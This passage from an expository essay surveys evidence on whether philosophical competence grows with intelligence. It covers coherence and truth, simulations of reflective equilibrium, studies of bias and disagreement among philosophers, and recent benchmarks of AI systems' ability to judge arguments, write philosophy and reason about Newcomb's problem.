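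Developers can partly measure how dependent AIs' errors are by testing them on questions with known answers. If two AIs each get 10 percent of the questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 percent. If both are wrong on 8 percent and give the same wrong answers, their agreement is worth little more than one AI's opinion. A low overlap would be encouraging but not conclusive, because AIs that make different mistakes in chemistry could still share a mistake about ethics that they learned from the same human culture.

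### Can a more coherent set of beliefs be less likely to be true?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be entirely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with the beliefs that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, which do not fit together well. Adding the belief that Tweety is a penguin explains how both can be true, so the set becomes more coherent. But the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, because the added belief could be false.

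Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo: 170 birds that can fly, 20 penguins, 10 ostriches and 800 animals that are not birds and cannot fly. Thirty are birds that cannot fly, so the first two beliefs, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, have a 3 percent chance of both being true. Only 20 are penguins, so adding the third belief, that Tweety is a penguin, lowers the chance that all are true to 2 percent.

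Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the proof, but the proof leaves out the reasons people have for their beliefs. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that the larger set of beliefs can be more probable when these reasons are included. Suppose three people answer one question each: Jane says Tweety is a bird, Carl says Tweety cannot fly and Rick says Tweety is a penguin. Each has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. Given only Jane's and Carl's answers, the probability that both are right is about 11 percent. The probability that all three are right, given all three answers, is about 24 percent. It is higher because Rick's answer adds evidence as well as another claim.

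A fair test of coherence must therefore include the evidence and compare sets of claims whose sources are equally reliable. Two later results show that coherence fails even this test. Both assume that the sources are independent and individually credible, and that a set's degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of its claims, separately and in combination.

Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that people have greatly overestimated the value of coherence. His theorem concerns two witnesses who say the same thing, when nobody is sure whether either is reliable. For example, suppose a reliable witness always names the culprit, an unreliable one picks a suspect at random, and two witnesses both name John. The table gives the probability that John is guilty.

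| | Each witness has a 20 percent chance of being reliable | Each witness has a 50 percent chance of being reliable |
|---|---|---|
| John is one of 2 suspects | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| John is one of 10 suspects | 0.58 | 0.93 |

Any measure of coherence that scores the two cases of agreement differently gets one of the columns wrong. If it scores agreement on one suspect out of ten as more coherent, because that agreement is more striking, the counterexample is the first column, where that agreement is less likely to be correct. If it scores it as less coherent, the counterexample is the second column, where that agreement is more likely to be correct. Olsson proved that every measure has this problem unless it scores all cases of complete agreement alike.

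An obvious objection is that John was more likely to be guilty from the start when there were only two suspects, so other things were not equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had already proved a similar result in 2003 that avoids this objection. They compared sets of three claims, where each set had the same probability of being entirely true before anyone reported it. For some pairs of sets, one is more likely to be true when the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other is more likely to be true when the sources are more reliable. A measure of coherence has to rank the two sets without considering how reliable the sources are, so whichever set it ranks as more coherent will sometimes be less likely to be true.

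Some philosophers try to avoid these results by holding even more things equal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could make coherence a sign of truth by definition. Others accept the results and defend coherence as a rule of thumb. Staffan Angere's computer simulations support them. On almost all of the established measures of coherence, a more coherent set was also more probable in most cases. This is a good defence when the sources have some credibility, as in a court or a laboratory, but it does not help someone who is unsure whether moral intuitions have any.

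### Simulating reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a thinker adjusts judgments and principles until they fit together. Philosophers usually describe the method too loosely to tell whether it would lead people to agree. Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned the method into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021).

The model has a small set of sentences, some of which imply others. The agent starts with judgments about some of the sentences, then repeats two steps. It picks the theory that best combines fitting its judgments with saying a lot in a few principles. It then revises its judgments to fit the theory better without moving too far from its initial ones. It stops when neither step changes anything. Three weights set how much fit, simplicity and faithfulness to the initial judgments count.

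One example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. An agent that starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5 contradicts itself, because 2 rules out 4. It ends up rejecting 2 and adopting 1, which implies the other three, as its only principle. Another agent starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Sentences 1 and 2 contradict each other but would serve it equally well as principles, so it chooses between them at random.

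In 500 runs from random starting judgments, 95 percent of the agents reached the best state available by the model's own scoring. Three quarters of those agents reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all of the agent's judgments and nothing else. In another 500 runs with random weights, 88 percent reached the best state available.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to test whether agents with different starting points end up agreeing. Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of logical connections among seven sentences and gave each set to two agents with different starting judgments, which made 26,000 runs. In 13,621 runs the agent could reach a full equilibrium, and in about three quarters of these it could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one possible equilibrium, and in 648 of these (27 percent)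 both agents had the same one.

Agents often moved closer to each other without fully agreeing. The share of pairs of agents whose judgments could all be true together rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. But 17 percent of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible, because each agent chose a simple theory that contradicted the other's.

Freivogel also tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of connections, the computer tried all 2,186 possible starting points, a total of 65,580 runs. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ones. Yet in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. Freivogel thinks this is not a serious problem, because real people who reached such different results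 would compare them and think again, which the model's agents cannot do.

Much of the convergence seems to come from the preference for simple, powerful theories. The share of compatible pairs rose from 18 to 57 percent when simplicity had a high weight, but only from 13 to 23 percent when it had a low weight and faithfulness to first judgments had more. This supports the worry about AIs that all prefer simple theories. The agents in Freivogel's runs moved towards agreement even though their sentences are only symbols, with no facts to make them true or false.

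The simulation in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) was less encouraging. Its agents consider cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with an agent's rule, the agent may ignore the intuition, change the rule, make the rule stricter or looser, or return to the case later. Groups of ten agents that began with different rules usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Even agents that began with the same rule and the same intuitions often diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently.

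The two simulations modelled different kinds of agent, so their results do not directly conflict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents could not reconsider a case once they had accepted or rejected it, so early choices limited later ones. Freivogel's agents could see all seven sentences at once and revise any judgment. People are probably more like the first kind of agent, and a superintelligence would be more like the second. But results from only seven sentences may not hold for a real moral outlook. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants. They could draw no general conclusion about how well the models perform, because the models' behaviour depended too much on details such as the number of sentences.

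### When coherence is a guide to truth

Coherence is a good guide to truth when each judgment has some connection with the truth and the judgments do not share the same errors. A superintelligence could do more than people to avoid shared errors. It might discover, for example, that 20 of its intuitions about punishment came from one legal tradition, and count them as one piece of evidence. It could also look for judgments from very different sources, such as AIs trained without human writing.

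Incoherence is a more reliable sign of error than coherence is of truth. If a set of beliefs contradicts itself, at least one of them is false, wherever they came from, and a superintelligence would find more of these contradictions than people do.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily meet the first condition. In the example of the 100 suspects, even a brilliant detective would need to learn how often such witnesses are right before working out exactly how much weight to give each one. Detectives can learn this from old cases where the culprit was later identified. There are no such cases for intuitions about whether it is rational to take one box or whether the past exists, so a superintelligence would have to estimate the reliability of those intuitions from its other beliefs.

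## Do people who reason better hold more accurate philosophical views?

If philosophical competence comes with general intelligence, people who reason better should be right about philosophy more often. Nobody can check this directly, because there are no agreed right answers. Researchers instead measure things they expect to correlate with being right.

One test of accuracy is whether a person's views resist irrelevant influences. If someone thinks an act is fine when they hear about it first and wrong when they hear about it second, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken. But a person can also give the same wrong verdict every time. Testing for consistency among a person's views has the same limitation, since a coherent Caligula who valued cruelty would pass.

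Researchers can also check whether experts come to agree. Agreement is weak evidence of truth if the experts all had the same teachers, but disagreement limits how many of them can be right. If 40 percent of experts support the most popular of several competing answers, at least 60 percent have not found the right one, whichever it is.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral dilemmas sways professional philosophers less than other people. The order affected philosophers and two comparison groups about equally. It even affected which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that using one person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Sixty-two percent of philosophers supported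 this doctrine after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 percent did after the other.

Their second study was a better test of expertise. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar that was about to kill five people. In one, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it or by dropping a person through a trapdoor.

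Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). People who read about flipping the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, or slightly good, while those who had just read about the push or the drop gave it 4.2, or slightly bad. When the switch came first, 24 percent rated the switch and the push equally, compared with 45 percent when the push came first. The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers, but found none.

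Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each story, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the stories affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they had a settled opinion were no less affected. When the switch case came second, the share who rated the two acts equally rose from 26 to 56 percent among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42 to 52 percent among the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but the figures provide no evidence that order affected them less.

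Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. The safe plan would save 200. The risky plan had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. In this story and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky plan when they read about deaths and 32 percent when they read about people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent. The wording must therefore have determined the choice of at least 47 percent of the philosophers.

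Some people swayed by the wording may not have been making a mistake. Both plans save 200 people on average, so someone who thought them equally good might have let the wording break the tie. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe plan better when it is worded that way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second story people read, but the effect there was smaller.

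The experiments also tested quick judgments, while philosophers normally spend months on an article and then face other people's objections. Philosophers' considered principles may be steadier than their reactions to stories. In the second study, 59 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when the switch came first and 62 percent when it came second, so the earlier effect on this principle did not reappear. But their views on another principle did shift, with 32 percent saying that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less directly after reading about the trapdoor, compared with 22 percent after reading about the push.

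Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases and found that the ethicists still showed some of them, but had a slight advantage in some cases. Many philosophers had expected better results. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post introducing the study on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, explains that early experiments on irrelevant influences on judgment almost always tested people without philosophical training, so defenders of philosophical intuition could say that trained philosophers would do better.

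Personality can also affect expert judgment. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz reported in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) that extraverts were more inclined to think people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do, and that expertise in the free will debate did not remove this tendency. Being outgoing is not evidence about free will, so something irrelevant to the truth influences at least some experts' intuitions about it.

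### Reflection, intelligence and bias

Philosophers reason better than most people on some tests. *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes a study of about 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times as well on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention another study, which found that philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Yet philosophers are about as easily swayed by order and wording as other highly educated people, so noticing a faulty argument and having steady moral intuitions seem to be partly separate skills.

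In *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, Nick Byrd tested whether people who score well on reflection tests hold different philosophical views, using two studies with a total of 1,299 philosophers and laypeople. People with higher scores were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, and more willing to harm one person to save several in a trolley problem. But most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared when Byrd controlled for factors such as education, personality and gender.

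Even a strong link between reasoning scores and philosophical views would not show that the better scorers were right. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, so it rewards people who distrust their first reactions. If belief in God rests partly on intuition, these people will be less likely to believe in God, whether or not God exists. Their atheism can be treated as a sign of accuracy only by someone who already thinks intuition is a poor guide to religion.

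Intelligence does little to make people fairer to views they dislike. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed many kinds of experiments and found that the size of this bias had very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. When the car was German, 78 percent thought the United States should ban it, but when it was an American Ford, 51 percent thought Germany should ban it.

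The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that intelligence also has little to do with how much wording sways people who each see only one version. These findings come mostly from university students, whose intelligence varies less than the whole population's, so the studies could miss a modest effect. Still, they are a reason to doubt that more intelligent people are automatically fairer. Intelligence makes it easier to find flaws in an opponent's argument, but also to find excuses for one's own.

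### Do good reasoners choose philosophy, or does philosophy make them?

Philosophers may score well on reasoning tests because the subject attracts good reasoners. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) examined the records of more than half a million undergraduates at hundreds of American institutions. Students with stronger verbal skills were more likely to choose philosophy, as were those who were more curious, open-minded and intellectually rigorous. After allowing for these differences, philosophy students still scored higher than students in every other subject on tests of verbal and logical reasoning and on a measure of good habits of mind.

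This study is the best evidence so far that studying philosophy improves reasoning. It is not conclusive, because the students chose their own subjects, and those who chose philosophy might have improved faster whatever they studied. The tests also use only questions with known answers, so the results don't show whether better reasoning makes anyone's views about free will more accurate.

In *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, an article about their research, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) add that their measures don't show whether students later use these abilities for truth and justice or for personal gain. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition therefore applies to people as well as AIs.

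### How far do philosophers agree?

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (David Bourget and David Chalmers, 2023) reports the survey that found philosophers split over Newcomb's problem. They invited 7,685 philosophers in 2020, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest were undecided, objected to the question or favoured something else. On a few questions, people could support more than one answer.

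| Subject | Most popular answer | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| The external world | It exists and we can know about it, 80 | Everything is mental, 7 |
| God | Atheism, 67 | Theism, 19 |
| Morality | Moral realism, 62 | Moral anti-realism, 26 |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism, 59 | We have it, and determinism is false, 19 |
| The mind | Entirely physical, 52 | Not entirely physical, 32 |
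| Time | Past and future are as real as the present, 40 | Only the present exists, 18 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take two boxes, 39 | Take one box, 31 |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics, 37 | Duty-based ethics, 32 |

These figures put an upper limit on how many philosophers can be right. On the last three subjects, most do not hold the right view, whatever it is. The sample was not random, but when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for the biases they could measure, few of the figures changed by more than 3 percentage points.

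Specialists sometimes agree with each other more than philosophers in general do. For example, 73 percent of decision theorists favor taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, while 21 percent favor taking one. They are nearly twice as likely as philosophers in general to be right if taking two boxes is correct, but about a third less likely if taking one is correct.

Support for two boxes also rises with experience. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 18 percent of philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey favoured one box and 16 percent favoured two, while most had no view or gave another answer. Among faculty members, 21 percent favoured one box and 31 percent favoured two. As with the decision theorists, the cause could be what people learn or who stays in the subject. Prinzing and Vazquez compared students' abilities before and after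 university, but nobody has tracked undergraduates' views about Newcomb's problem in the same way.

Established philosophers seem to change their minds slowly. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, and support for most positions changed by less than 2 percentage points. More people may have changed their minds than this suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If so, many philosophers changed their views over eleven more years of thought without moving closer to agreement.

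### Has philosophy made less progress than science?

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, compares how far experts in philosophy, mathematics and the natural sciences have moved towards agreement on the right answers to what were once the big questions of their fields. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and had partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert picked problems that he hoped mathematicians would solve in the coming century, while Russell was introducing readers to some that had lasted for millennia. But few people would expect better-matched lists to reverse the result.

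Optimists, like the commenter on Dai's post, reply that solved problems stop counting as philosophy. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics were all once part of philosophy. Chalmers accepts that this explains some of the difference. However, the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind is related to the body. Reclassifying the solved problems also doesn't explain why the remaining ones are so hard.

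Some questions were settled within philosophy. Chalmers suggests that philosophers came to agree that all people are equal, though he adds that society's views were changing at the same time, so argument may not fully explain the agreement. Daniel Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved many earlier problems and that new ones on the same topics have replaced them, which makes philosophy appear to have made less progress than it has.

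Chalmers thinks philosophers are best at agreeing that a theory is false. His leading example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which Gettier's counterexamples are supposed to have refuted. Yet in the survey he later ran with Bourget, 24 percent of respondents still accepted or leaned towards that theory. If this question counts as settled, then a settled question in philosophy can have much less agreement behind it than one in chemistry.

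In the same survey, 42 percent of philosophers said there had been a lot of philosophical progress, 47 percent said a little and 4 percent said none. People can make progress on a question without agreeing on the answer, by understanding the question better or seeing more of the possible answers. But if an AI only helped people understand the rival moral theories better, they would still have to choose one.

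### Why do able people go on disagreeing?

Chalmers's explanation begins with what he calls premise deniability. Scientists and mathematicians can reach surprising conclusions from observations and axioms that nearly everyone accepts, but an argument for a big philosophical conclusion almost always needs a further premise that opponents can reject without much embarrassment. They then improve their theory to avoid the argument, which leads to "sophisticated disagreement". Chalmers also thinks disagreement is about as common among the ablest philosophers as among the rest, although he offers this only as an impression.

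One would expect this pattern if people reason in the same way from different starting points. Philosophers often agree that anyone who accepts one claim must also accept another, but disagree about whether to accept the first. In the 2020 survey, 70 percent of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, which would hardly be possible unless something besides evidence and logic affected their conclusions.

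The way philosophers work may make it harder for them to agree. The Aristotelian Society's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that they have divided the big questions into small technical ones, as scientists do, which seems to assume that they can rely on one another's findings. Yet many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert. Chalmers considers several such social explanations, including that philosophers are rewarded more than scientists for disagreeing. He finds it hard to believe that these differences alone explain why biologists could map the human genome while philosophers still argue about the mind.

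People might instead lack some faculty that philosophy requires, as McGinn believes they lack one needed to understand consciousness. The evidence that reasoning skill and steady intuitions do not always go together fits this idea, but it fits equally well with people reasoning from different starting points. Nearly everyone would also have to lack the faculty, or it would have to be so hard to recognise that those who had it could not convince the rest. Perhaps people lack it because selection never favoured philosophical ability, but that would not explain why they are so much better at abstract mathematics, which selection did not favour either.

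Philosophical questions may be very hard. Peter van Inwagen argues that humans are probably not intelligent enough to answer them. He reasons that our record shows we are not far above the necessary level, and that being exactly at it would be a coincidence, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that people seem to be barely clever enough for a great deal of science and mathematics, so the same may be true of philosophy. He leaves the matter open, and suggests that if humans are below the level, machines more intelligent than us might answer the questions.

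### From human reasoners to more capable ones

Most of these studies compare people who are all fairly good at reasoning. Nearly everyone in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study had a doctorate, so it compared kinds of training rather than levels of intelligence. The results therefore count against the idea that philosophical training makes moral intuitions steadier, but they count much less against the idea that far greater intelligence would.

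A skill can also make almost no visible difference until it passes a certain level. Suppose solving a problem takes 100 correct steps in a row. Someone who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will solve it 0.6 percent of the time, and a more careful person who gets each step right 97 percent of the time will solve it about 5 percent of the time. Both nearly always fail, so a survey would find little agreement even among the best reasoners. But a thinker who got each step right 99.9 percent of the time would solve it 90 percent of the time. If philosophy is hard in this way, disagreement among able humans is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would achieve.

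Making fewer mistakes per step would help a thinker very little with some famous philosophical problems, such as Newcomb's problem. The arguments for taking one box and for taking two each fit on a page, and philosophers have checked every step many times. To make progress, the thinker would need to find a consideration that everyone has missed, or a better reason to trust one of the two premises.

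Human intuitions may also vary less than those of other possible minds. People have similar brains, feel pain and grow up in families, so they share many assumptions without arguing for them. The broadest agreement in the table is about the external world, whose existence is one of the assumptions Nozick thought evolution had built into us. Agreement among people could therefore make philosophy look easier for minds in general than it is.

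## How good are current AI systems at philosophy, compared with their other abilities?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts with 337 results on open problems. According to *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, the company said the average result took about three hours of computing. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the new manuscripts "so horribly written" that nobody could read them without an AI's help, but thought there was a lot to learn from them. Mathematicians can tolerate bad writing if a proof is correct, and they have ways to check whether it is.

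Nothing similar has happened in philosophy. Two days after the release, the Cambridge philosopher and computer scientist Strohmaier wrote in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that there were no well-documented cases of an AI solving a philosophical problem. Human philosophers would also struggle to name a problem they had solved to everyone's satisfaction in the last few years, so the comparison is a little harsh. But the pattern goes beyond philosophy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

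Solved problems are too rare in philosophy to be a useful measure. Researchers have learned more from smaller tasks, such as telling a good objection from a bad one.

### Judging arguments

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument for it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other subjects, and experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. For most of the ratings, the experts were not shown where a critique came from, but they could often tell from the style that an AI had written it.

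AIs then rated the same critiques. If an AI ranked two critiques of the same position in the opposite order from Emery Cooper, who had rated nearly all the critiques, its error grew by the difference between Cooper's two ratings. Reversing critiques that Cooper rated 0.9 and 0.2 added 0.7 to the error, so mistaking a bad objection for a good one increased the error much more than misordering two of similar quality.

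| Judge | Average error | Approximate share of the largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50 percent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 0.158 | 46 percent |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.146 | 42 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 0.090 | 26 percent |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.080 | 23 percent |

The last column assumes that random ratings produce half of the largest possible error, as they should on average. In less than two years, the best models went from barely beating chance to making less than half as much error as random ratings would. Their ranking also closely matched their ranking on general tests, as we would expect if philosophical competence comes with general intelligence.

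However, an AI judge could score well just by recognising writing style, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, while those that AIs wrote were more often weak. The test also measures agreement with one careful philosopher, who could be wrong.

One of the largest mistakes concerned this argument, which is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

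1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Claude Opus 4 scored a bad critique of an argument about Bertie and Aunt Dahlia at 0.9 out of 1, while three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The critique says that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true whatever Bertie ought to do. A good critique would say that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Giving the model worked examples prevented some of these failures but not all.

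Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference on this test, although training them to do so has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with extended reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that models mostly learn this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. That would count against the by-product answer, but the newest model they tested dates from August 2025, and models have become much better at reasoning since then.

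### Understanding other people's positions

AIs do well at working out what somebody else thinks. For example, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested whether AIs can recognise in judges' writing the competing views that legal philosophers hold about what makes something the law. Natural lawyers think morality is part of the answer, while legal positivists think law depends only on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted.

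Three people trained in legal philosophy read 220 opinions from 110 US Supreme Court cases. They answered 14 questions about each opinion, including whether it leaned towards natural law or positivism. On average, two of them gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, and the leading AI models agreed with these three people almost as often as the people agreed with each other. The models also had trouble with many of the same questions as the people.

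Ten models then had to predict how a judge would answer the main question in a case. They received a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions, but not the judge's name. The test used one majority opinion and one dissent from each case, with opposite answers, so a model without a profile would get exactly half right. With the profiles, the models averaged 62 percent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 percent.

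Without a profile, the models sided with the majority 91 percent of the time, perhaps because they remembered how these cases came out. The profiles raised their accuracy on dissents from 9 to 41 percent and lowered it on majority opinions from 91 to 83 percent. The models therefore used the philosophical information, though often not enough to change their first answer. These results don't show whether natural lawyers or positivists are right.

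Results in ethics are similar. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to list what a good response should take into account in each of 100 moral problems from the MoReBench benchmark. The best models' lists included 89 percent of the considerations on the human experts' lists. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 89 out of 100 on criteria drawn from three ethical theories, compared with 74 for humans. It scored higher than humans on all 14 criteria, with the largest gap on practical wisdom (79 to 59).

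Scores like these show that AIs rarely overlook a standard consideration. But people can agree on every consideration and still disagree about what to do, as Anna and Ben did about the drowning child. Also, a marking scheme that gives points under three rival theories cannot show which theory is right.

AIs are worse at judging how widely people disagree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had language models simulate individual philosophers and compared the results with the PhilPapers survey. The simulated philosophers were too much alike, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field very similar views. But about one in five real decision theorists, for example, favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who relied on simulated experts could easily conclude that an open question was settled.

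### Writing philosophy

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the work to how "a heavy-handed supervisor" writes with a PhD student in some fields.

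The article is good evidence that an AI can produce publishable philosophy under close supervision, but weak evidence about what an AI would do alone, because Goldstein chose a claim worth defending, and that may be the most important part. Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored work. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's explanation that journals exist partly to identify talented researchers, and that researchers have few other ways to prove themselves. This reason for excluding AIs applies however well they write.

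Commentators rate AI philosophy lower when no human supervises it. Bentham's Bulldog puts current models' answers to philosophical questions below those of PhD students but above those of most undergraduates. Strohmaier says models still struggle to produce truly original insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points. An AI-written computer science paper that Strohmaier reviewed overemphasized trivial details and left important ones in an appendix. That suggests poor judgment about what matters, and philosophers need good judgment as much as logic.

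Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, are running a fairer test, a contest for essays that are primarily AI-generated. According to *AI Philosophy Competition*, the judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, and entrants must explain how they produced each essay. The deadline was October 31, 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) remarks that the judges lean towards technical areas of philosophy, where AIs may do better. Entrants can also generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three, so the winners will show what AIs can do when a human chooses among their attempts. Human-written essays are not eligible, so the judges will not be comparing AI and human essays blind.

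One small study did make that comparison. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. They interviewed the participants every year and had them rate philosophical answers by people and AI without knowing which was which. In the interviews, the participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally questioned whether it could think philosophically at all.

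In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) reports that, in a later version of the study, participants who denied in interviews that AI could do real philosophy still rated its answers, when blind to their source, as original in ways usually associated with human philosophers. As participants came to recognise AI's formal skill, they distinguished it more sharply from what they called genuinely philosophical thinking, which they connected with embodied experience, responsibility and a willingness to question one's own concepts.

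Meng and colleagues see this partly as a failure to update expectations and partly as a chance for philosophers to say more clearly what they value. Weinberg also suspects that some philosophers are raising their standards defensively. Raising a standard can be reasonable, since someone who learns that a machine can write a tidy argument may realise that tidiness was never what made an argument good. But a standard that requires a human body would exclude every AI, however accurate its beliefs, so it would not measure philosophical competence in the sense that matters here. The study had only 16 participants, too few to establish how common either attitude is.

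### Do better models converge on a decision theory?

If philosophical competence comes with general intelligence, more capable AIs should come to agree about Newcomb's problem. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues looked for such a pattern in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some of their questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Others ask which choice is right, which decision theorists disagree about.

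Models that did better on the undisputed questions tended to answer the disputed ones in line with evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box. Each model's attitude was also fairly consistent across different kinds of question, so the answers were not just random.

The result may be the start of convergence, but other explanations also fit. Better models may have absorbed more of the online writing in which one-boxing is popular. The companies that built the best models may also have trained them to be cooperative, and evidential reasoning often favours cooperation between similar agents. Most human specialists favour two-boxing, so if skill leads to the truth, either they or the better AIs are an exception, and the correlation does not show which. The by-product answer also predicts that capable systems would find an argument that persuades their opponents. These models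 did not produce one, though newer models have long since replaced them.

### More coherent, but not necessarily wiser

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied a broader kind of agreement in *Utility Engineering* (2025): whether an AI's preferences agree with each other. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, which no ranking can fit. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. Larger and more capable models had far fewer circular preferences, and a single scale of values predicted their choices better.

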